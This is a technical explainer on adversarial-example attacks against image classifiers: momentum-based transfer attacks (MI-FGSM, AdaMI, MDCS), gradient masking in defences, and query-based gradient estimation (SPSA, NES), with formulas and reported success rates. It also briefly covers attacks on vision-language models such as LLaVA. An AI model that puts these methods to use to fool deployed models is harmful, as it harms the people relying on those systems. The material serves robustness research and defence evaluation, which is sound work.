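# Momentum attacks and simultaneous-perturbation attacks: transfer to unseen models and attack without gradients

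## Background: attacks with and without access to the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern was no stronger at any point than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly and the altered copy a gibbon, the latter with high confidence, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

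Goodfellow and colleagues found the pattern from the model's gradient, the set of numbers that measure how fast the model's error rises as each pixel value changes. Many attackers have no useful gradient, because the model may run on someone else's server or its design may make its gradients misleading or uninformative. An attacker can instead build the altered image on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. Momentum, a running sum of past gradients, can make this work more often. The attacker can also send the target many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from its outputs, which becomes practical when each trial changes all the pixels at once (simultaneous perturbation).

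Most of the evidence comes from image classification on two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet contains a large number of photographs in 1,000 classes, some as similar as different breeds of sled dog. CIFAR-10 contains images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten clearly distinct classes. Inception networks, a family that began with GoogLeNet, apply filters of several sizes side by side. ResNets add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others.

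### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original image, y for its true class and x* for the altered image. The loss J(x*, y) measures how wrong the model is; it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. Training pushes the loss down, and the attacker tries to push it up:

maximise J(x*, y) subject to ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

This is the untargeted version, in which the attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class and lowers the loss for that class instead.

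The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 values, so an L2 limit of 16 would let the attacker change one value by 16 or all of them by about 0.03 each. The same ε therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. Unless stated otherwise, ε below refers to L-infinity on the 0 to 255 scale. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, where a budget of 8 becomes about 0.031. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to 16 or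 less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

Real attackers don't have to respect this limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the setting is "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

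### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, spends the whole budget in a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component. Each pixel value therefore moves by ε in the direction that would raise the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why so crude a step works. Suppose the model has n weights of average magnitude m. Changing every input by ε, in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, shifts the output by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the shift in the output grows with n, and an image has many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. For a simple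 linear classifier, the FGSM step is the most damaging one the budget allows. In a deep network, the gradient at x may be a poor guide by the time the image has moved a distance ε.

The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) therefore takes small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))}

Clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this iterative attack as the "basic iterative method". They changed each value by 1 per step and took 20 steps when ε was 16.

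Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same update from a different starting point:

x₀ = x + a random change within ε, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under L-infinity this is clipping, and Carlini and colleagues call the two methods nearly identical apart from the random start. The random start lets an attacker repeat the attack from a different point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions.

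### Levels of access

All three formulas need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's architecture and weights. Researchers call access to both white-box access, and anything less black-box access. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the black-box cases by what the attacker can see.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can do |
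|---|---|---|
| Full | Architecture, weights and gradients | Run FGSM, I-FGSM or PGD on the target itself |
| Scores only | A score or probability for every class | Estimate the gradient from changes in the scores |
| Labels only | The top class | Search for the boundary between classes |
| None | Nothing while building the image | Build the image on another model |

Labels are much harder to work with than scores because most small changes to an image don't change its label. Attacks that use only labels therefore need many more queries, where a query is one evaluation of the target on an input the attacker chooses. The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for an attacker who can observe only the target's outputs, while many papers on transfer use it for an attacker who sends no queries.

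In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate, a model they have full access to, and then submits the resulting image to the target. This requires computation on the attacker's own machine, and the surrogate may not resemble the target closely enough for the attack to work. In a query attack, the attacker needs no surrogate but must evaluate the target repeatedly. Estimating a single gradient for a 299-by-299 image by changing one pixel value at a time would take hundreds of thousands of queries, while simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) gets a rough estimate from two. Queries may still cost money, and a large number of them can expose the attacker.

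Some attackers combine the two. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent artificial inputs to a model hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a surrogate on the labels it returned. They then built adversarial examples on the surrogate, and the hosted model misclassified 84.24% of them. They also found that the gradients of such surrogates correlate with those of the target, which suggests why transfer works.

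### Why the stronger attack transferred worse

Papers report the strength of an attack as either a success rate or an accuracy under attack. Success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, so a higher figure means a stronger attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that the target still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two do not always add up to 100%, because papers differ on whether to count images that the model already gets wrong without an attack. For example, a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack scored 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8. It misclassified the other 54.2% of the images, but it misclassified 12.7% with no attack.

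By 2017, evidence suggested that the attack that does best on the surrogate is not the one that does best on the target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights, built adversarial examples on the first with ε = 16 and tried them on the second. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for I-FGSM. An iterative attack aimed at the class the model rated least likely fooled the model it was built on more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of those successful examples also fooled the other copy.

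Those percentages exaggerate the gap between FGSM and I-FGSM because they leave out every image that failed to fool the first copy, and FGSM failed there more often. Across all images, the second copy's error rate was 52% under FGSM and 51% under I-FGSM. A clear gap remained only on a stricter test, which counted an error when the true class was not among the model's top five guesses. On that test, the error rate was 28% under FGSM and 17% under I-FGSM.

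Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found a clearer reversal. On an Inception v3 surrogate, I-FGSM succeeded 100% of the time and FGSM 72.3%. When they tested the same images on Inception v4, I-FGSM succeeded 22.8% of the time and FGSM 28.2%. They tried four surrogates, each against six other models, and FGSM did better in 22 of the 24 pairings. Both exceptions had Inception v3 as the target. Neither method fooled an unseen model more than 38% of the time. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with newer networks. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, I-FGSM did worse than FGSM on all twelve of the other models and defences they tested.

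Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that taking many steps overfits the image to the surrogate, making it depend on details of that network's parameters that other networks do not share. Dong and colleagues accepted this explanation, added that a single step underfits, and proposed MI-FGSM, in which each step follows an accumulated sum of gradients instead of only the latest one.

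### Defences and masked gradients

The main defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model on them. Mądry and colleagues describe it as choosing the weights that minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget. Because training includes an attack, a weak attack can produce a weak defence. Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack, which takes little compute, to make adversarial training practical on ImageNet. At ε = 16, their Inception v3 then classified 73.9% of one-step examples correctly, up from 29.5%, but only 1.5% of examples from the iterative least-likely-class attack. They were somewhat reassured that iterative examples seldom transferred, so an attacker without access to the model could make little use of them.

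Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that a one-step attack directly on the same model caused errors on 26.6% of images. One-step examples built on an undefended Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3%, even though this attacker knew less about the target model. Adversarial training had curved the loss so sharply around each image that the gradient there no longer pointed to the adversarial examples, which still existed. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the error rate to 64.8%.

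This is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. It can arise by accident, as it did here, or by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness when classifying an image, and others used computation so deep that gradients vanished or exploded.

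Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to counter accidental gradient masking. The method adds adversarial examples built on other, fixed models to the training data, and the new model cannot distort those models' gradients. For the hybrid network Inception ResNet v2, this cut the error under the worst transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%. The model stayed vulnerable to iterative attacks on itself, so its protection still depended on iterative attacks transferring badly from other models.

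Masking also makes black-box attacks useful to people with full access to the model, because neither transfer attacks nor query attacks use the target's gradient. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, and Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as strong evidence of masking. A failed gradient-free attack shows much less, because a defence that thresholds its output scores can block attacks that depend on those scores, and the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 did poorly against models that behave randomly.

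## Mathematical analysis of momentum in sign-based attacks

MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with an accumulated gradient in place of the current one.

### The algorithm line by line

The attacker first fixes the budget ε, the number of steps T and the decay factor μ. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Set the step size α = ε/T, the accumulated gradient g₀ = 0 and the starting image x₀ = x.
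2. Compute the surrogate's gradient ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) at the current image.
3. Normalise this gradient and add it to the sum: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁
4. Move every pixel value by α: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for T steps in all, and return the last image.

A step size of α = ε/T keeps the image within the budget, because T steps add up to at most ε. The attacker only has to keep pixel values between 0 and 255.

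Line 3 divides each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its components. I-FGSM does not need this step, since the sign function discards the size of the gradient. Momentum, however, adds up gradients from successive steps, and one gradient a hundred times larger than the rest would determine nearly all the signs of the sum. Dong and colleagues normalised because they saw the size of the gradient vary from step to step, and they noted that any other norm would do. The usual loss makes such variation likely. Its gradient is close to zero while the model gives the true class almost all the probability and grows as that probability falls, so without normalisation the first few gradients would have little effect on the sum.

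The decay factor sets how fast old gradients fade. At μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago has one eighth the weight of the current one. At μ = 1, the value Dong and colleagues used, all gradients count equally, and at μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM.

The idea comes from the heavy-ball method, which the mathematician Boris Polyak published in 1964 for finding the minimum of a function f. It adds part of the previous move to each new one:

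xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ∇f(xₜ) + βₜ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

The added momentum term acts like the inertia that carries a rolling ball over small bumps and along narrow valleys. Dong and colleagues hoped it would likewise carry the image past poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss, which they thought caused overfitting.

Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared MI-FGSM with the heavy-ball method in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*. With a constant step size and no perturbation budget, the heavy-ball method is equivalent to following an accumulated gradient. MI-FGSM also normalises each gradient, takes a sign and stays inside a box, so convergence proofs for the heavy-ball method do not carry over to it. A heavy ball with βₜ = 1 has no friction and never comes to rest. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 also has no friction, but the sign fixes the size of each move at α and the attack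 stops after T steps.

Dong and colleagues also gave versions for other settings. Under an L2 budget, line 4 becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

This keeps the relative sizes of the components, so a pixel value with a larger accumulated gradient moves further. The targeted version, for a chosen class y*, steps down the loss instead of up:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*)‖₁, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

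The 2017 paper omits the gradient symbol from the numerator of the formula for targeted attacks, so the formula as printed adds a single number to a vector.

### An example with two pixel values

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, with ε = 16, T = 4 and μ = 1, so that α = 4. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the four gradients are fixed in advance instead of recomputed at each new image, and that each already has an L1 norm of 1.

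| Step | Gradient | Change so far, I-FGSM | Accumulated gradient | Change so far, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (8, 0) | (1.3, 0.1) | (8, 8) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (12, 4) | (1.9, 0.5) | (12, 12) |
| 4 | (0.7, −0.3) | (16, 0) | (2.6, 0.2) | (16, 16) |

The second value goes up and down under I-FGSM and ends where it began. Under MI-FGSM, it rises at every step because the accumulated gradient stays positive.

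Momentum has steadied the direction, but it has also enlarged the perturbation. Both perturbations stay within the same L-infinity budget, but their L2 lengths are 16 for I-FGSM and 22.6 for MI-FGSM. Along the average gradient, (0.65, 0.05), the loss rises by 10.4 for I-FGSM and 11.2 for MI-FGSM. In this example, MI-FGSM's perturbation is therefore 41% longer, but its rise in loss is only about 8% larger.

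The outcome also depends on μ and the order of the gradients. With μ below 0.75, the second component of the sum turns negative at steps 2 and 4, and MI-FGSM ends at (16, 0), as I-FGSM does. It ends there even with μ = 1 if the gradients come in the opposite order, starting with (0.7, −0.3), because the second component then changes sign at every step.

Dong and colleagues found that successive updates on Inception v3 pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. They thought the steadier path might help the image escape regions peculiar to one model, and that the perturbation's larger L2 norm might also help transfer. These explanations are hard to separate because steadier signs produce a larger perturbation.

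### Why sign steps can fail to converge

An optimisation method converges if it gets as close as desired to the best value, given enough steps. Convex functions are the standard test because they are bowl-shaped and any local minimum is also the global one. An attacker maximises a function instead of minimising it, but this is equivalent to minimising the function's negative.

Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, gave a convex function on which sign steps fail:

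f(x₁, x₂) = c·|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with c between 0 and 1

The minimum is at (0, 0). With c = 0.5 and a starting point of (1, 1), the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) where x₁ is larger than x₂ and (−0.5, 1.5) where it is smaller; where they are equal, either is a valid choice. Its sign is therefore (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so each step lowers one coordinate by as much as it raises the other. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays at 2, and f never falls below its starting value. No choice of step sizes helps, because taking the sign discards the fact that one component is three times the other in magnitude. Ordinary gradient descent keeps that information and lowers the sum at every step.

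Karimireddy and colleagues state that their counterexamples extend to sign steps with momentum. For this function, the result depends on the decay factor μ. With μ below 0.25, the search stays on the line. With μ = 1, a gradient of (1.5, −0.5) followed by one of (−0.5, 1.5) sums to (1, 1), so the next step moves toward the minimum.

Full momentum has a different problem, which appears when minimizing |x|. Starting at x = 1 and taking small fixed steps, the search accumulates a large gradient sum on its way to 0. Cancelling that sum takes as many steps on the other side, so the search swings between 1 and −1 without settling.

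A sign step is also an ordinary gradient step with an unusual step size. For pixel value i with gradient component gᵢ,

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

The step size is therefore α/|gᵢ|, which grows as the gradient shrinks. With α = 1.6, a component of 0.1 gets a step size of 16, and a component of 0.001 gets 1,600. The pixel value moves by 1.6 in both cases, even if it was 0.1 from its optimum. Ordinary gradient steps get shorter near an optimum because the gradient shrinks there, while sign steps overshoot and come back.

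In MI-FGSM, the accumulated gradient replaces gᵢ. The second pixel value in the earlier example had step sizes of 10, 40, 8 and 20. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, plotted the step size for a randomly chosen pixel value in real attacks and found no steady decline under either I-FGSM or MI-FGSM.

Sign steps do converge under stronger assumptions. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) makes the case for L-infinity smoothness as the natural one: if no coordinate changes by more than r, the L1 norm of the change in the gradient is at most H·r, for some constant H. For a function L with this property, *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) contains a proof that T sign steps of size η reach a point where

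‖∇L‖₁ ≤ (L(x₀) − min L) / (Tη) + Hη/2

Both terms go to zero if η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the second term remains if η is fixed. I-FGSM uses η = ε/T, so the first term is (L(x₀) − min L)/ε however many steps the attacker takes. More steps do not move the image any further because each one is shorter. Many image classifiers also lack the required smoothness because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so the gradient jumps where a unit's input crosses zero.

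### Falling transfer with more steps

Tao, Dai and colleagues linked non-convergence to a drop in transfer success as the number of steps grows. They made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16 and tested them on Inception v3. The success rate of I-FGSM fell from 37.1% at step 2 to 15.5% at step 20. The success rate of MI-FGSM also fell with more steps, although it had held up well over the ten steps that Dong and colleagues tested.

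Tao, Dai and colleagues attribute the falling transfer to step sizes that do not decay, which keep the attack from converging to the surrogate's maximum. Overfitting, in which the image exploits the surrogate too much, fits their results at least as well. I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.7% of images, so it easily raised the loss there. They also describe the falling transfer as overfitting in their supplement.

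### Replacing the sign

Recent fixes keep momentum but replace the sign with a more stable step size. Their forerunner, AdaMSI-FGM by Long and colleagues, divides each component of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its past squares, and computes the momentum weight from the sizes of the last two gradients. For a concave loss with bounded gradients, Long and colleagues proved that regret over T steps grows no faster than √T. Regret is the gap between the loss reached and the best possible loss, summed over all steps, so the average gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

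AdaMSI-FGM did better than MI-FGSM in 18 of 24 pairings of a surrogate and an unseen model, tied in one and did worse in five. The 18 included all twelve pairings in which the unseen model was adversarially trained. However, AdaMSI-FGM was slightly weaker than MI-FGSM on each of the four surrogates themselves. If better optimisation caused the gains, it should have shown most clearly on the surrogates.

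#### AdaMI

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, proposed AdaMI. It accumulates gradients as MI-FGSM does, then keeps a running average v of the squared accumulated gradient for each pixel value:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · (gₜ₊₁)²

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √(vₜ₊₁ + δ))

These operations apply to each pixel value separately. Π is the same projection as in PGD, and δ = 10⁻²⁰ prevents division by zero. A single small accumulated gradient no longer produces a huge step size, because v still contains earlier, larger values. When β = 0, v is the latest square, so the division leaves only the sign and AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM.

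The theorem assumes a concave loss with bounded gradients, step sizes αₜ = α/√t, and a momentum weight μₜ = μλᵗ⁻¹ with λ < 1, so the momentum decays to zero. It bounds the gap between the highest loss within the perturbation budget and the loss at the average of all T images. In the worst case, the bound shrinks as 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it.

Tao, Long and colleagues give a full proof only for a version of AdaMI without the division by √v, and sketch the rest by reference to earlier work. The theorem also allows β = 0, and if μ is small as well, AdaMI takes almost exactly the sign steps that stay on the line in Karimireddy and colleagues' example. Either the proof fails in that case, or the constant hidden in the bound is enormous.

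The full argument is also of little use for short attacks. One term of its bound contains μ/((1 − λ)²T), and the experiments used λ = 0.999, so 1/(1 − λ)² is a million. The experiments ran for only ten steps, but with μ = 1, this term takes about 10¹² steps to shrink to the size of the leading 1/√T term.

#### Monotonically decreasing steps

Tao, Dai and colleagues identified a weakness in running averages like AdaMI's: they can fall, which lets the step size rise again. Their method, monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise steps (MDCS), rules this out by keeping the smallest step size so far. For each pixel value,

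dₜ = min(1/|gₜ₊₁|, dₜ₋₁), with d₀ = 1

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αₜ · dₜ · gₜ₊₁)

When the accumulated gradient is the largest so far and at least 1, the pixel value moves by the full αₜ, as in MI-FGSM. A smaller accumulated gradient moves it proportionally less. In the two-pixel example, with αₜ = 4 and μ = 1, MDCS ends at (14.4, 4.8). The second pixel's gradient is weak and erratic, so its value changes much less than under MI-FGSM.

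The theorem again assumes a concave loss, bounded gradients, fading momentum and step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, and it gives the same 1/√T rate for the average image. Its proof tracks the distance to the best image, weighted by the inverse of the step size. Most of these terms cancel from one step to the next, but only if the step size never rises. Taking the minimum guarantees this. The final printed bound omits a factor of 1/T from one term, so it would not shrink to zero. The factor follows from the preceding lines, and restoring it corrects the bound.

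The printed algorithm has a more practical problem. After L1 normalisation, the components of a gradient for a 299-by-299 colour image average less than 0.000004 in absolute value. With the cap d₀ = 1, almost every move would then be a tiny fraction of αₜ, and the image would barely change. Dividing the gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum would solve this.

The experiments also depart from the theorem by keeping αₜ constant and using the last image instead of the average. With αₜ = γε/T and γ between 2 and 4, a pixel value can move two to four times as far per step as under MI-FGSM. In the paper's tests, transfer improved as γ increased, then levelled off above 2. The two methods therefore differ in both decay and maximum step size, and some of the gain over MI-FGSM may come from the longer steps.

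#### Measured gains

Both groups ran ten steps on ImageNet-type images, with ε = 8 for AdaMI and ε = 16 for MDCS. The table gives success rates on models that the attack did not use.

| Repair | Surrogate | Unseen model | MI-FGSM | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMI | ResNet-34 | Inception v3 | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| AdaMI | ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | 47.2% | 51.5% |
| AdaMI | ResNet-34 | ConViT-B | 12.3% | 13.3% |
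| MDCS | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 36.3% | 41.3% |
| MDCS | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| MDCS | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 12.5% | 13.4% |

VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, ViT-B is a vision transformer, and ConViT-B is a transformer with some convolutional features. The gains are mostly small, and when the surrogate was Swin-T, another vision transformer, AdaMI did worse than MI-FGSM on four of seven unseen models. AdaMI also raised the Fréchet inception distance from 30.3 to 34.6 with the ResNet-34 surrogate. A higher distance means that the features of the altered images differ more from those of the originals, so part of the gain may again reflect a larger change to the image.

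MDCS lowered success from 17.4% to 16.2% against HGD, a defence that removes noise from images before classifying them. It helped more with some attacks on models that match images to captions, and in one test raised transfer from a CLIP model to TCL from 25.2% to 33.4%. Tao, Dai and colleagues also found that success stayed steadier as they increased the number of steps, which is useful to an attacker who cannot tell when to stop.

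### From the surrogate's loss to transfer

Both convergence theorems depend on a concave loss. Tao, Long and colleagues and Tao, Dai and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original image. But a convex function can also rise, so the higher loss does not show that the function is concave.

The usual loss of a linear classifier is convex in the pixel values. A ReLU network is linear within each small region of its input space, so its loss is convex there as well. A convex function reaches its maximum over the perturbation budget at a corner, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε. Sign steps of constant size lead to a corner, although not always the best one, while shrinking steps may stop before reaching one.

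Even if the loss were concave, the theorems would apply only to the surrogate. The target has a different loss, which can change which attack works better, as the two-pixel example shows. Suppose the target's gradient is (0.6, 0.2) everywhere. The I-FGSM change of (16, 0) raises the target's loss by 9.6, and the MI-FGSM change of (16, 16) raises it by 12.8. If the gradient is (0.6, −0.5) instead, I-FGSM still raises the loss by 9.6, but MI-FGSM raises it by only 1.6. Convergence on the surrogate does not determine which case applies. Tao, Long and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is "influenced by multiple factors beyond the optimization process".

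The theory is more relevant when the attacker has full access to the target, because the attack then maximises the target's own loss. Both groups tested this case on models that answer questions about images. On PrismVLM, accuracy under attack was 26.0% with MI-FGSM, 21.5% with AdaMI and 22.8% with MDCS. On LLaVA-1.5, AdaMI lowered it from 20.9% to 18.5%, while MDCS made no difference.

Adding momentum improves transfer far more than replacing the sign does. Tao, Long and colleagues also tested AdaGrad, an older optimisation method that replaces the sign with an adaptive step size but has no momentum. From ResNet-34 to Inception v3, I-FGSM succeeded 20.6% of the time and AdaGrad 21.4%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its success rate to 36.8%, and replacing the sign as well added another 1.6 points.

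## Mathematical analysis of the simultaneous-perturbation estimate

Momentum uses gradients that the attacker already has, but an attacker who sees only a model's scores must estimate the gradient from them. The number of queries this takes depends on how many pixel values each trial changes. Below, f is the function the attacker wants to raise or lower, x is the current image, D is its number of pixel values and g is the gradient of f at x.

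### Changing one value at a time

The classical estimate moves a single pixel value up and then down by a probe size δ, and divides the change in f by the distance between the two trials:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x − δeᵢ)] / (2δ)

The vector eᵢ has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each pixel value needs its own pair of evaluations, so a full gradient takes 2D evaluations. Each step of an iterative attack therefore takes 6,144 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image (D = 3,072) and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 colour image (D = 150,528).

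### Changing every value at once

Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, cut this to two evaluations, whatever the size of D. The method draws a random vector v, usually with components of +1 or −1 at equal odds, and moves the whole image along it in both directions:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / (2δvᵢ)

The numerator is the same for every pixel value. When vᵢ is +1 or −1, dividing by vᵢ is the same as multiplying by it, so the estimate is a single number times v. For a linear function, that number is g·v, the sum of the products gⱼvⱼ.

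Take f = 3a + b − 2c, whose gradient is (3, 1, −2) everywhere.

| Direction v | g·v | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 6 | (6, 6, −6) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 4 | (4, −4, −4) |

Every estimate is wrong, but their mean is (3, 1, −2). The table covers all eight cases because reversing a direction changes the sign of both g·v and v, which leaves the estimate the same. The errors cancel because the estimate for a is 3 + v_a·v_b − 2v_a·v_c, and each of the last two terms is positive as often as it is negative.

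For a linear f, a small step along ĝ changes f in proportion to g·ĝ = (g·v)², which is never negative, so the step never decreases f. If g·v = 0, as with the direction v = (1, −1, 1), the estimate is zero and the image does not change.

### Bias on curved functions

For a curved function, the mean of the estimates is slightly off. A Taylor expansion shows by how much. Write H for the second derivatives of f and T for the third:

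f(x ± δv) = f(x) ± δ Σ gⱼvⱼ + (δ²/2) Σ Hⱼₖvⱼvₖ ± (δ³/6) Σ Tⱼₖₗvⱼvₖvₗ + …

Subtracting one trial from the other removes f(x) and the second-derivative term, which are the same on both sides. Dividing by 2δ and multiplying by vᵢ leaves

ĝᵢ = Σ gⱼvⱼvᵢ + (δ²/6) Σ Tⱼₖₗvⱼvₖvₗvᵢ + …

The average of vⱼvᵢ is one when j = i and zero otherwise, so the first sum averages to gᵢ. In the second sum, a term survives only if its four indices form matching pairs. The bias is therefore

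E[ĝᵢ] − gᵢ ≈ δ² (Tᵢᵢᵢ/6 + ½ Σ Tᵢₐₐ), summing over all a ≠ i

Halving δ cuts the bias to a quarter. The argument requires f to have a bounded third derivative. *Cyclic Stochastic Optimization* (2017) cites Spall's 1992 paper for the same order of bias.

*Stochastic Variational Optimization* (Bird, Kunze and Barber, 2018) gives Tᵢᵢᵢ a weight of ½ instead of 1/6. A weight of ½ is correct for Gaussian directions but not for ±1 directions. For example, if f = x³, the two-sided difference is 3x² + δ², which has an error of δ². The third derivative is 6, so the weight must be 1/6.

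Changing one value at a time leaves only the Tᵢᵢᵢ term in the bias. Simultaneous perturbation adds D − 1 other terms, so its bias can be much larger at the same δ, even though it shrinks at the same rate as δ decreases. A vector of ±1s has length √D, so the trial images are δ√D away from x instead of δ.

### Dividing by the direction or multiplying by it

Spall's formula divides by vᵢ, which restricts the choice of directions. For a linear function, it gives

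ĝᵢ = gᵢ + Σ gⱼvⱼ/vᵢ, summing over all j ≠ i

If vᵢ can come arbitrarily close to zero, the ratios can become arbitrarily large. The mean exists only if the first inverse moment of the distribution, the average of 1/|vᵢ|, is finite, and the variance exists only if the second, the average of 1/vᵢ², is finite.

A Gaussian fails both conditions because it puts too much probability near zero. The ratio of two independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The average of a thousand such ratios is as widely scattered as a single one, so more queries would not help. In *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, Spall (1998) also rules out the ordinary uniform distribution but allows one with a gap around zero.

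Natural evolution strategies (NES) avoid the problem by multiplying. With u drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one in each component, the paired version is

ĝ = [f(x + δu) − f(x − δu)] / (2δ) · u

For a linear function, component i of the estimate is gᵢuᵢ² plus terms gⱼuⱼuᵢ for j ≠ i. The average of uᵢ² is one and the other terms average to zero, so the mean is again the true gradient. Only δ appears in a denominator, so the inverse moments of uᵢ don't matter. With ±1 directions, multiplying by uᵢ and dividing by it give the same estimate. *Theoretical Study and Comparison of SPSA and RDSA Algorithms with Different Perturbations* covers the wider family of methods that multiply by the direction, called random-direction stochastic approximation.

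Multiplying by a Gaussian direction also has an exact interpretation. Let F(x) be the average of f(x + δu) over all u, a blurred version of f. Then

∇F(x) = E[f(x + δu) · u] / δ

Bird and colleagues obtain this by differentiating the Gaussian density instead of f, so f may have jumps or corners. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the gradient of F but biased for the gradient of f.

Using one evaluation per direction instead of two, as the formula for ∇F allows, adds f(x)·u/δ to every estimate. This term averages to zero, but its size grows as δ shrinks. If f(x) = 10 and δ = 0.01, it adds an error of around 1,000 to each component. Pairing x + δu with x − δu removes the term. Subtracting f(x) from every trial also removes it and needs only n + 1 evaluations for n directions, although Bird and colleagues note that second-derivative terms then add some noise. In *A One-measurement Form of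 Simultaneous Stochastic Approximation* (1997), Spall examined a single-evaluation version of SPSA, which he later described as usually less efficient than the paired one.

### How noisy the estimate is

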